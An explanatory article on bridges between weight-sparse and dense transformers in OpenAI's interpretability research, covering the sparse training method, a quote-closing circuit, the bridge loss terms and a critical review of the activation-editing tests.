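# Bridges between sparse and dense models in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer research

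## Why connect a sparse model to a dense one?

A bridge is a pair of learned functions that translthe internal activity, or activations, of one language model into those of another. One model is dense. It is an ordinary transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and nearly all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are nonzero. The other is weight-sparse, meaning that training has forced most of its weights to exactly zero. At a given point in the network, the bridge's encoder predicts the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and its decoder does the reverse.

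*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) showed that people can read parts of a weight-sparse model almost like a wiring diagram. But such models are far too expensive to train and run at scale. The models in everyday use are dense, and they are largely unreadable in this way. The paper therefore proposed bridges, which translate between a sparse model and a dense one. If the translation is accurate, a finding about the sparse model might carry over to the dense model.

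The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

### What makes a dense model hard to read

A transformer turns each token (a word or a fragment of text) into a vector, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers, an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this in terms of a residual stream, the vector for each token that the sublayers update in turn. Each sublayer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes an output, and adds it back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all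 earlier sublayers. Each coordinate of the stream is called a channel.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the head copies to the later token. An MLP block works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of channels, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. A circuit is a set of these parts, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out one behaviour.

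Circuits would be easier to find if each neuron represented one thing, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features packed together this way interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear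 function can filter out small amounts of noise, so the benefit of representing more features often outweighs the interference. These results led to the hypothesis that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparse ones.

Superposition makes the weights harder to interpret, as well as the neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note by Anthropic researchers, gives an example from a one-layer model. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although that sequence never occurs in the training data. This connection is more likely a by-product of fitting a great many connections through 256 channels than a rule the model learned, though anyone reading the weights would take it for one.

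One common way to find readable circuits in a trained dense model is to learn new coordinates in which its activations look sparse, then search there. Gao and colleagues object that such methods make circuits readable by abstracting away computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may reflect the choice of abstraction as well as the model. They instead train a sparse network directly.

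### Training a model that is mostly zeros

Gao and colleagues start with an architecture close to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. After each step of AdamW, a standard training algorithm, they keep only the largest-magnitude entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, which starts at 100% and usually falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The pattern of zeros can change during training because AdamW still updates every weight, and a zeroed weight becomes nonzero again if its update is large enough. They also restrict activations, though much more mildly, with a function called AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute value and leaves about one activation in four nonzero.

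With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which makes it harder to spread a concept across many of them. Leo Gao, the project's lead, distinguishes weight sparsity from the more familiar activation sparsity in a forum note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity makes each feature fire rarely but does not limit how many other features it connects to. Zeroing the weights limits those connections and guarantees that no interference weights remain.

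These models are small and narrowly trained. Most have eight layers, 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. Their training data is Python code generated by two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models: 25 billion tokens meant to resemble Python in general, and 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code, which the researchers hoped would make interesting circuits visible at small scale. The models' circuits are therefore for Python, and provide little direct evidence about natural language.

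To find circuits, OpenAI's researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string to predict whether `.add` or `+=` comes next. For each task, they pruned the model, searching for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head's query, key or value, or a single residual channel as a sublayer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

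The search gives every node i a learned number τᵢ and a switch, which is on when τᵢ is positive and off when it is negative. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The search minimises the sum of the task loss and a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A switched-off node is frozen at its average activation over the pretraining data rather than at zero, which is called mean ablation, so it supplies a constant but carries no information about the prompt. The goal is normally to find the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

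By this measure, circuits in a weight-sparse model are roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. In the reverse test, ablating only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact badly damages performance on the task. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the language model less capable. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both circuit size and capability.

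Small circuits are only a proxy for understanding, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledge, and a February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, questions whether the pruned circuits match what the full model computes. A different test, which involves no pruning, supports the same conclusion as the 16-fold result. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) zeroed single weights one at a time and noted where the model's predictions changed. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then checked the rule on fresh text. The rules held up reliably for about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. Those dense models were trained on different data, so a fairer comparison is between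 a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and the same training set of simple stories, where the rates were 9.6% and 1.5%. The sparse models' advantage looks real, but most of their nonzero weights still have no short description that holds up.

### The circuit that closes a string

The clearest example in Gao and colleagues concerns quotation marks. A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The pruned circuit for matching the quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

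1. The embeddings of the two possible opening tokens, `("` and `('`, write to different residual channels.
2. In the first MLP block, two neurons combine those channels into two signals. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of quote. A "quote type classifier" is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In layer 10, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and passes over the tokens in between.
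4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token, where its sign tips the prediction towards a double or a single closing quote.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. With so few connections, the authors hope that someone could have traced the mechanism without knowing the task in advance. The channel that the head writes to also keeps its meaning outside the task. Across the pretraining data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The authors picked this node for its clarity and say that others are messier.

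The researchers also picked the quote task for its apparent simplicity, and spent about a day of one researcher's time on it. A circuit that counts nested brackets was harder to work out. Its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The quote circuit also comes from a somewhat older model of 118 million parameters, trained by a slightly different method, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes that accompany the released code. The circuit's central idea reappears in the bridge experiments, where the researchers edit a quote type classifier in a four-layer sparse model and transfer the edit to a dense one.

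### What the zeros cost

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. A modern GPU does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply large, contiguous blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues report that an Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations a second on its tensor cores and about 60 trillion on everything else. When the nonzero weights are scattered without a pattern, the chip can either process whole blocks on the tensor cores, where nearly all the multiplications are by zero, or process only the nonzero weights on its slower general-purpose units, the CUDA cores. Gao and colleagues found the CUDA cores faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero.

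Engineers who run other sparse language models face the same choice. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews programs that run models with moderately sparse weights. One of them, FlashLLM, loads the weights in compressed form and then expands them to dense blocks for the tensor cores. Another, SparTA, splits each matrix into two parts. It sends the part with at least two zeros in every group of four to tensor cores that can exploit that pattern. It sends the rest to the CUDA cores, which can become overloaded.

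Training adds further computation, because computing the update for a sparse weight matrix still requires multiplying two dense matrices. Some of the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty comes from fixable causes, such as the many neurons that become permanently inactive, and Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the penalty but not eliminate it. Even a purpose-built chip would need extra wiring to route each weight individually, which takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. They also report that keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

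### Two aims for bridges

The circuits found in a weight-sparse model are not known to hold for dense models. A dense model trained on the same data could, for example, use a different mechanism to close strings. If the circuits were known to carry over, the extra compute that sparse models need would matter less.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for building bridges. They want to apply their methods to existing dense models, which need much less compute than sparse ones. They also want reason to believe that the circuits in sparse models are mechanistically analogous to those in dense models. They already had some evidence of this. Tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict tend to be hard for a dense one, with a correlation about as strong as that between two dense models that differ only in their random starting point. But two quite different mechanisms could have difficulty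 with the same tokens. The bracket-counting circuit, which averages over the context, gave a stronger hint. The researchers predicted that very long lists would dilute the average and cause errors, and such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability.

A bridge allows a more direct check. The researchers train a new sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with loss terms that push the two to compute matching things at every sublayer. They then test whether editing a meaningful channel in the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), presents two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training. One is to extract circuits from existing dense models, and the other is to make the training more efficient.

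Bridges were still a side project. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao writes that the main hope is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The paper came out in November 2025 and appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Its conference abstract still describes the results on existing dense models as "preliminary".

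## How are the bridges trained?

Gao and colleagues give the new sparse model as many layers as the existing dense one, so that each sparse sublayer has a dense counterpart at the same depth. There is a bridge just before each sublayer. In the published experiments, both models have four layers with two sublayers each, so there are eight bridges. Each bridge translates the residual stream separately at every token.

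### The encoder and the decoder

Write dᵢ for the dense model's residual stream just before sublayer i, and sᵢ for the sparse model's stream at the same point. The encoder fᵢ is a linear map followed by AbsTopK, and the decoder gᵢ is only a linear map. Leaving out any constant offsets:

fᵢ(dᵢ) = AbsTopK(Eᵢ dᵢ)

gᵢ(sᵢ) = Gᵢ sᵢ

Eᵢ and Gᵢ are matrices of learned weights. They can be rectangular, so the two streams need not have the same number of channels.

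Suppose Eᵢ turns a dense vector into the four numbers (0.3, −2.1, 1.4, −0.2). With k = 2, AbsTopK keeps the two entries furthest from zero and returns (0, −2.1, 1.4, 0). ReLU, a more common function that zeroes every negative number, would return (0.3, 0, 1.4, 0) and lose the −2.1. The sign matters because a channel in the sparse model can mean one thing when positive and another when negative, as the quote type classifier does.

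The decoder gives each sparse channel a fixed direction in the dense stream. It multiplies each direction by its channel's value and adds the results. Changing one sparse channel therefore shifts the decoder's output along one direction, which lets the researchers carry an edit from the sparse model to the dense one.

### A sparse autoencoder with a language model in the middle

In a footnote, Gao and colleagues remark that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose hidden layer is the sparse model's residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the standard form, for an activation vector x:

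z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The hidden layer z holds the features, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. W and V are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the features, weighted by λ. The same paper found that TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features, gave a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than ReLU. AbsTopK is a version of TopK that can also keep negative values.

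In a bridge, the encoder corresponds to W, the decoder to V, and the sparse model's stream to z. A bridge's code has to match the activations that the sparse model, a working language model, computes from the text, whereas an ordinary autoencoder may use any sparse code that reconstructs x well.

Autoencoders, the older method, produce a list of features for each layer but don't show how a feature in one layer leads to a feature in the next. Notes on a talk by Gao give this gap as a motivation for the project. They also mention transcoders, which predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, and whose errors compound. In a bridged model, the sparse model's own weights supply the connections, so a researcher can follow an edge from a channel to a neuron and see how strongly one affects the other. However, those weights describe how features interact in the sparse model. The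 dense model might combine the same features differently, and training can discourage this only through activations and predictions.

The comparison with an autoencoder is also slightly inexact. The encoder's output contains exact zeros, but the sparse model's residual stream rarely does, because the model applies AbsTopK to what each sublayer reads and writes, not to the stream itself. Even an ideal encoder would miss the stream's smaller entries. If the true stream were (0.1, −2.0, 1.5, 0.2), the best two-entry match would be (0, −2.0, 1.5, 0), which leaves out less than 1% of the stream's squared size. The loss would be larger for a stream with many middling entries. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser concentrates the stream in fewer large values, which should reduce this loss.

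### The four loss terms

Training minimises the ordinary pretraining loss and three terms specific to bridges. The paper reports no experiment that removes any of these terms, so the explanations of their purpose below are inferences from the formulas.

**Pretraining loss.** This is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly:

L(pretrain) = −average over t of log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

Here p is the probability that the sparse model, running alone, gives to the actual next token. Only this term scores the predictions of a complete sparse run, from the sparse model's own embeddings to its own output. Without it, the sparse model might work well only when combined with the dense model, and the researchers would be looking for circuits in a poor language model. This loss is in some tension with the others because it rewards the sparse model for predicting the text correctly even where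 the dense model gets it wrong.

**Normalised squared error.** At every bridge, this term compares each translation with the activations it should match:

L(NMSE) = Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) ]

The sum runs over the eight bridges. The paper does not define the normalisation, but the usual choice is NMSE(a, b) = ‖a − b‖² / ‖b‖². A perfect translation then scores 0 and a translation of all zeros scores 1, whatever the scale of the activations. If the bridges were trained only on the final predictions, an encoder could learn to produce activations that make the later sparse sublayers predict well but look nothing like the sparse model's normal stream. A channel that tracks quote type in ordinary runs might then represent something else in the encoder's output.

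**KL divergence for dense-to-sparse passes.** A hybrid forward pass starts in one model, crosses a single bridge and finishes in the other. Write Sparseᵢ for running the sparse model from sublayer i to the end, and y for the dense model's ordinary next-token probabilities:

L(dense→sparse) = Σᵢ KL( y, Sparseᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)) )

KL divergence has the standard definition KL(y, q) = Σᵥ y(v) log(y(v)/q(v)), where v runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the hybrid reproduces the dense model's probabilities exactly. If the dense model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the hybrid gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37.

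Squared error alone could miss mistakes that seriously affect the hybrid's predictions. In a stream with hundreds of channels, an encoder could reproduce nearly all of them accurately and lose only the channel for quote type. The squared error would barely change, but the hybrid would lack the information it needs to close the string correctly. The dense-to-sparse term penalises this failure directly. It also trains the later sparse sublayers to work with the encoder's imperfect output.

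**KL divergence for sparse-to-dense passes.** With Denseᵢ for running the dense model from sublayer i to the end, the last term is:

L(sparse→dense) = Σᵢ KL( y, Denseᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)) )

The dense model is the fixed target, so the sparse-to-dense loss can improve only the decoder and the sparse sublayers before the crossing. It trains those early sublayers to compute what the rest of the dense model needs. The dense-to-sparse passes don't test this, because most skip the sparse model's early sublayers and the others pass those sublayers' output only to later sparse sublayers. Without the sparse-to-dense term, the sparse model could drop a small but important signal. The decoder would still reconstruct most of the dense stream, and the missing signal would cause errors only later in the dense model.

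An earlier experiment on autoencoders gives some support for using both squared error and KL. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted autoencoders into the middle of GPT-2 small, whose own weights they froze. They compared three ways of training them, choosing examples that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

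| Training objective | Average active features | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the insertion point | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence of the final predictions | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence plus squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

Training on squared error alone produced features for details that hardly affect the predictions. Training on KL alone needed the fewest features, but the activations in later layers differed much more from the original model's, so the network may have been reaching similar outputs through different computations. Adding squared error at later layers largely fixed this while keeping most of the reduction in features.

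The analogy is limited because Braun and colleagues did not train a second language model. They also measured the later-layer error inside the altered run, whereas the bridge loss compares the two models' unmixed runs. None of its terms applies to the activations in a hybrid pass after it crosses from one model to the other. If the translation is accurate, those activations should stay close to the receiving model's normal ones, but the loss does not enforce this.

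### 256 mixtures, 14 with one switch

Each of the eight sublayers could come from either model, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. Two of these use one model throughout, and 14 switch exactly once, at any of the seven boundaries between sublayers and in either direction. The two KL sums together contain 16 passes because they also include a switch straight after the embedding in each direction, so that the embedding comes from one model and all eight sublayers from the other.

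Gao and colleagues would ideally train on every mixture, and they describe the single-switch passes as a "first order approximation" to that. In mathematics, a first-order approximation counts the effect of each small change separately and ignores how changes combine. Here, each change is a crossing between models. If the errors from the crossings simply add up, keeping each one small also keeps the total low for mixtures with several crossings. But if one crossing's error makes the next one worse, those mixtures can fail even though every single-switch pass works.

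Training leaves out the other 240 mixtures, 42 of which switch twice. These 42 include a run that is dense except for one sparse sublayer in the middle. Such a run would most directly test whether the sparse sublayer can replace its dense counterpart, since the activations would enter through an encoder, pass through the sparse sublayer and return through a decoder.

The single-switch passes constrain individual sublayers to some extent. For example, two dense-to-sparse passes that switch just before and just after the fourth sublayer differ only in which model computes that sublayer and where the encoder is applied. Training pushes both passes towards the dense model's predictions, so the two versions of the sublayer should have nearly the same effect on the output when the sparse model computes the remaining sublayers. But differences that don't affect the rest of the sparse model might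 still affect the rest of the dense model.

Gao and colleagues write in the caption to their diagram of bridges that all paths through a mix of sparse and dense layers still perform well. This is better read as the aim, because the training they describe in the appendix covers only paths that switch once between the two models, and they report no measurements for the others.

Even the single-switch passes take a lot of computation. A hybrid pass can reuse the ordinary run up to the crossing and needs to compute only the sublayers after it. Covering every crossing in both directions then takes 72 sublayer computations, and the two ordinary runs take 16 more. Counting forward passes only, that is 11 times the 8 needed to train a sparse model alone. For L sublayers the multiple is L + 3, so a pair of 48-layer models, with 96 sublayers each, would need 99 times as many. The researchers could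 reduce this by sampling a few crossings at each step, but it is unclear from their description, which mentions hybrid passes at "various single locations", whether they did. The bridges add this computation to what weight-sparse training already requires.

### Details the paper leaves out

The November 2025 paper does not report how heavily each loss term counts, which matters because the terms partly compete. It also does not give the widths of the dense and sparse models in the bridge experiments or the share of the sparse model's weights that are nonzero. The defaults for the other experiments are a poor guide, since the bridged models have four layers instead of the usual eight and the paper warns that its settings varied over time. The paper also omits the number of entries that each encoder keeps and does not state whether the squared error adjusts the sparse model's weights or only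 the bridges.

More importantly, the paper does not report the final squared error for the bridges or the final KL divergence for the hybrid passes. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the bridges capture nearly all of the dense stream or only its largest and easiest part, or whether the hybrids predict almost as well as the dense model. They also cannot compare early crossings with late ones to see where in the network the two models agree least.

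OpenAI has released two bridged models, each with a configuration file for rebuilding it. These files give some of the missing settings, such as the widths, but the accompanying notes have only a "[todo]" where the exact training hyperparameters should be. The released code does not include bridge training either, according to *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, whose author wrote a version that does. Settings are available for some outside runs. For example, asher577's *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* lists a two-layer sparse model with 1,024 channels and 1 in 64 weights nonzero, encoders that keep a quarter of their entries, and 3 billion training tokens. Those settings are for a different pair of models, trained on simple stories, so they don't show which settings OpenAI used.

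## How is an edit carried to the dense model, and what did the tests show?

Gao and colleagues used bridges to carry an edit of one readable channel from a sparse model to a dense one on two of their 20 Python tasks. Both times, the dense model's predictions shifted as the channel's meaning suggested. But the paper leaves out most of the comparisons that would rule out other explanations.

### From a sparse channel to a dense edit

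Each task consists of pairs of prompts that call for different answers. In the quote task, one prompt opens a string with a double quote and the other opens the same string with a single quote. The researchers give the dense model one prompt (the presented prompt) and try to make it answer as if it had received the other (the counterfactual prompt).

1. They prune the bridged model on the task to find a small circuit that can perform it.
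2. They choose one channel from the circuit by hand. Ablating it should hurt performance on the task, and it should represent something recognisable.
3. They run the sparse model on both prompts. At every token, they subtract the channel's activation on the presented prompt from its activation on the counterfactual prompt.
4. They multiply each difference by the channel's row of the decoder, which is its fixed direction in the dense model, and rescale the result. This gives one dense vector per token.
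5. They multiply these vectors by a steering strength between 0 (no edit) and 1 (full edit) and add them to the dense model's activations at the same depth.

For a single token t, this comes to:

edit(t) = α · ρ · [c′(t) − c(t)] · w

Here c(t) and c′(t) are the channel's activations on the presented and counterfactual prompts, w is its decoder row, ρ is the rescaling factor and α is the steering strength. (With the decoder written as Gᵢsᵢ, as above, w is a column of Gᵢ. It is a row if the matrix is stored the other way round.)

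The edits to different tokens all lie along the same line and vary only in size and sign. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the edit is exactly zero until the two prompts differ. In the quote task, the edit starts at the opening quote.

The researchers add a difference to the dense activations instead of replacing them with the decoder's output, so any constant offset in the decoder cancels out. In a hybrid forward pass, the receiving model gets only the translation, but here any part of the dense activations that the bridge fails to capture stays in place. An edit could therefore succeed even if the bridge translated most of the stream badly, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the bridge is accurate overall.

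### Why the decoder needs rescaling

Each sublayer starts with RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream at each token by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry. The result always has an RMS of 1, however large the stream was.

The bridges translate the stream before this division, but the nodes that pruning selects are sublayer inputs after it. The researchers edit those nodes, so they have to convert the decoder from one scale to the other.

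Write s and d for the sparse and dense streams at one token, and ŝ = s / RMS(s) and d̂ = d / RMS(d) for the normalised versions. Leaving out constant offsets, training has made the decoder G satisfy d ≈ G s. Dividing both sides by RMS(d) and replacing s with RMS(s) · ŝ gives:

d̂ ≈ [RMS(s) / RMS(d)] · G ŝ

The rescaling factor ρ is therefore the sparse model's RMS divided by the dense model's. If the dense stream is typically twice as large as the sparse one, the decoder has learned to double the scale of its input. After normalisation the two streams have the same scale, so the doubling would make the edit twice as large as it should be. Multiplying by ρ, which is 0.5 here, corrects this.

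Gao and colleagues average the RMS values over a reference dataset instead of recomputing them at each token, so the edit will be somewhat too large or too small wherever the true ratio differs from the average. The derivation also ignores the AbsTopK function that the sparse model applies right after RMSNorm. For a one-channel edit, this matters only at tokens where the channel is too small for AbsTopK to keep.

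In an invented example, the dense model has only three channels. At the opening quote, the sparse channel has a value of 2.0 on the presented prompt and −1.5 on the counterfactual one. The ratio is 0.5, the steering strength is 0.5 and the decoder row is (0.2, −0.4, 0.1).

c′ − c = −1.5 − 2.0 = −3.5

α · ρ · (c′ − c) = 0.5 × 0.5 × (−3.5) = −0.875

edit = −0.875 × (0.2, −0.4, 0.1) = (−0.175, 0.35, −0.0875)

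At full strength, the edit would be twice as large, corresponding to the sparse channel's whole change from one prompt to the other. Even then, the dense activations would not equal those on the counterfactual prompt, which may differ in many other directions.

Editing after RMSNorm changes the input to one sublayer but does not directly change the residual stream, so the added vector can affect the prediction only by changing what that sublayer computes. This makes the test stricter than ordinary steering, which usually adds a vector to the stream itself. That vector can pass directly to the final matrix that scores the next token, and may raise a token's score without changing what any sublayer computes.

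### The two tests

Both tests use the same dense model, but each has its own bridged model. The paper does not explain why the researchers used two bridged models or whether either would have worked for both tasks.

In the quote type test, the researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string to close. They chose a channel that classifies the quote type and feeds the sparse model's last attention block. The circuit containing this channel resembles the quote-closing circuit described earlier. Moving the channel towards its single-quote value steeply raised the dense model's probability of producing a single quote.

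Gao and colleagues consider this consistent with the edit changing the quote type that the dense model stores at the opening quote. The last attention block would then copy the changed value forward. However, the edit can also change later tokens, and they do not report what happens when they edit the opening quote alone.

**Lines that end in a colon.** In Python, `while True` needs a colon after it, whereas `return True` ends with a newline. The second channel feeds the last MLP block. It is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply than the probability of a single quote had in the first test. (The figure's caption describes this edit the other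 way round, but the main text and the axis label agree on the direction given here.)

No attention block follows this MLP block to move information between tokens, so only the edit at the last token, `True`, can affect the prediction. In effect, the second test adds one vector to the input of one MLP block.

The authors describe the second result as consistent with a partial edit. There are several possible reasons for the weaker effect:

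- The dense model may spread the type of line over several directions, only one of which the edit changes.
- Earlier sublayers may already have written evidence for a newline into the stream, where it bypasses the edited block.
- The bridge may translate this channel less accurately than the first one.

The published measurements cannot separate these.

The results appear as two curves of probability against steering strength, with probability on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 1% to 10% looks as large as a rise from 10% to 100%. The text does not state the probabilities at full strength or how many prompts the curves are based on. Each graph has a "random" label that the paper never explains. It could refer to edits in random directions or to the probability of guessing correctly between two answers, so it isn't evidence that the researchers tested random directions.

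### Did the edits reverse the feature or just erase it?

My main concern would normally be that any large disturbance might produce a similar curve.

An edit that only destroyed the dense model's information about quote type would also make a single quote more likely. Suppose the model initially assigns 98% probability to a double quote and 1% to a single quote. After the edit, it could still tell from the context that a closing quote was due, but not which type, so it might assign each about 50%. The probability of a single quote would have risen almost fiftyfold, even though the edit hadn't switched the model's information from double to single.

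A reversal would make the single quote clearly more likely than the double quote, so the probabilities at full strength matter more than the steepness of the curve. The same applies to the colon. The researchers could also carry over an edit that moves the channel to its average value, which should erase the feature without reversing it. If the counterfactual edit had a much larger effect than the averaging edit, erasure could not explain the result. The paper reports no such comparison.

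It also describes no edits in random directions, a common control in research on steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested a simple method that averages the difference in activations between examples with and without a behaviour, using seven behaviours and four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The resulting directions had substantially larger effects than each of three alternatives: random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated outputs by the same amount.

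Such controls are needed because random directions can also have effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that in the language model OLMo, a random direction lowered the rate of the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The intended direction still had a much larger effect, and steering upwards with it produced rates 24 and 34 points above those for the random direction.

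One random direction may also be unrepresentative. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions, each matched in length to the steering vector, and the average standardised effect of steering stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever one was used. But the effect fell to about zero when the answers were in reversed form, so what a direction seems to control can depend on how the answers are encoded. Each bridge test tracks the probability of one output token, so it doesn't show whether the edit changed the underlying concept or only favoured that token.

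The bridge tests also lack a comparison with simpler steering methods. The obvious one, which needs neither a sparse model nor a bridge, is to run the dense model on both prompts and use the difference between its activations at the edited point as the edit. A bridge edit does not have to steer more strongly than this, since its aim is to explain the dense model, but the comparison would show how much the chosen channel leaves out. If the two edits had nearly the same effect, the channel would capture most of what the sublayer uses to tell the prompts apart.

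### What one channel can show

Even in a well-controlled test, an edit may change the model's answer without changing the quantity the model computes from. To test for this, Shih, Winnicki and Darve, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the internal representation of the current state. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time. With edits of the same rank in random subspaces, it did so about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a new state and not just a new answer.

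By contrast, Shih and colleagues found ordinary steering vectors that worked on two language tasks, but these were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change in activations between the prompts. When scaled down to the natural size, they had little effect.

Bridge edits have an advantage here because full strength corresponds to a natural change in the sparse channel. The paper does not report how the edit compares with the dense model's own change between the two prompts. Neither test checks whether the dense model uses the edited value in more than one way. In Python, for example, an apostrophe needs a backslash inside a single-quoted string but not inside a double-quoted one. If the edit changed the stored quote type, it should affect how the model handles apostrophes as well as which quote closes the string.

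Bridge training fits the decoder to reconstruct the dense stream, so a sparse channel that tracks quote type will tend to get a direction that varies with quote type in the dense model. That is only a correlation, and the dense model might not use the direction. The edits add causal evidence, because changing the direction affects the dense model's output in the predicted way, although erasure remains a possible explanation.

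The tests are much weaker evidence that the two models share a circuit. Both edits are in the last layer, and the dense model could have worked out the quote type or the type of line by a quite different method before then. To test more of the quote circuit, the researchers could also edit the sparse model's quote detector, which its attention head uses as a key. If the dense model works the same way, its attention should move away from the opening quote.

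The researchers instead moved one hand-picked channel per task, and they do not report how many other channels or tasks they tried. They also relied on pruning to choose the channels. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found that pruning can select nodes that play a different role in the full model. The researchers partly guard against this by showing each channel's activations on pretraining text as well as on the task.

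The paper also gives no matching curves for the sparse models. Applying the same edit at the same strengths in both models would show whether the sparse model predicts the size of the dense model's response, not just its direction.

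## How far do the tests go towards explaining large dense models?

A circuit traced in a bridged sparse model explains the dense model only if two conditions hold. The circuit must describe what the sparse model actually computes, rather than being a by-product of pruning, and the sparse model must compute its answers the same way the dense model does. The two editing tests provide evidence mainly about the second condition, and only for the last layer of a four-layer model.

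### Matching sublayers can work differently inside

Bridge training compares the two models at the boundaries between sublayers. If the translations were perfect, each sparse sublayer and its dense counterpart would turn equivalent inputs into equivalent outputs. For example, if the quote type reaches the last token in the third attention block of one model, it should do so at the same depth in the other. But many sets of weights can compute the same function, so matching at the boundaries doesn't determine how each block computes its output.

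Here is an invented example, with two tiny MLP blocks that both copy a number x to their output:

block A: ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

block B: ReLU(x + 10) − 10

Blocks A and B both return x whenever x is −10 or more. Suppose x is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Block A then has one neuron for each type of quote, whereas block B has a single neuron that is nearly always active. Comparing the blocks at their boundaries can't distinguish them unless an unusual input pushes x below −10. At x = −12, for example, block A returns −12 and block B returns −10. A researcher who used block A's circuit to explain block B would therefore predict block B's output correctly for ordinary inputs but not for these extreme ones.

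Attention has the same ambiguity. A head can find the opening quote by matching a query to a key, or attend evenly to every token and copy a value that is near zero except at the quote. Either way, the quote type reaches the last token, although with even attention the signal weakens as the text gets longer.

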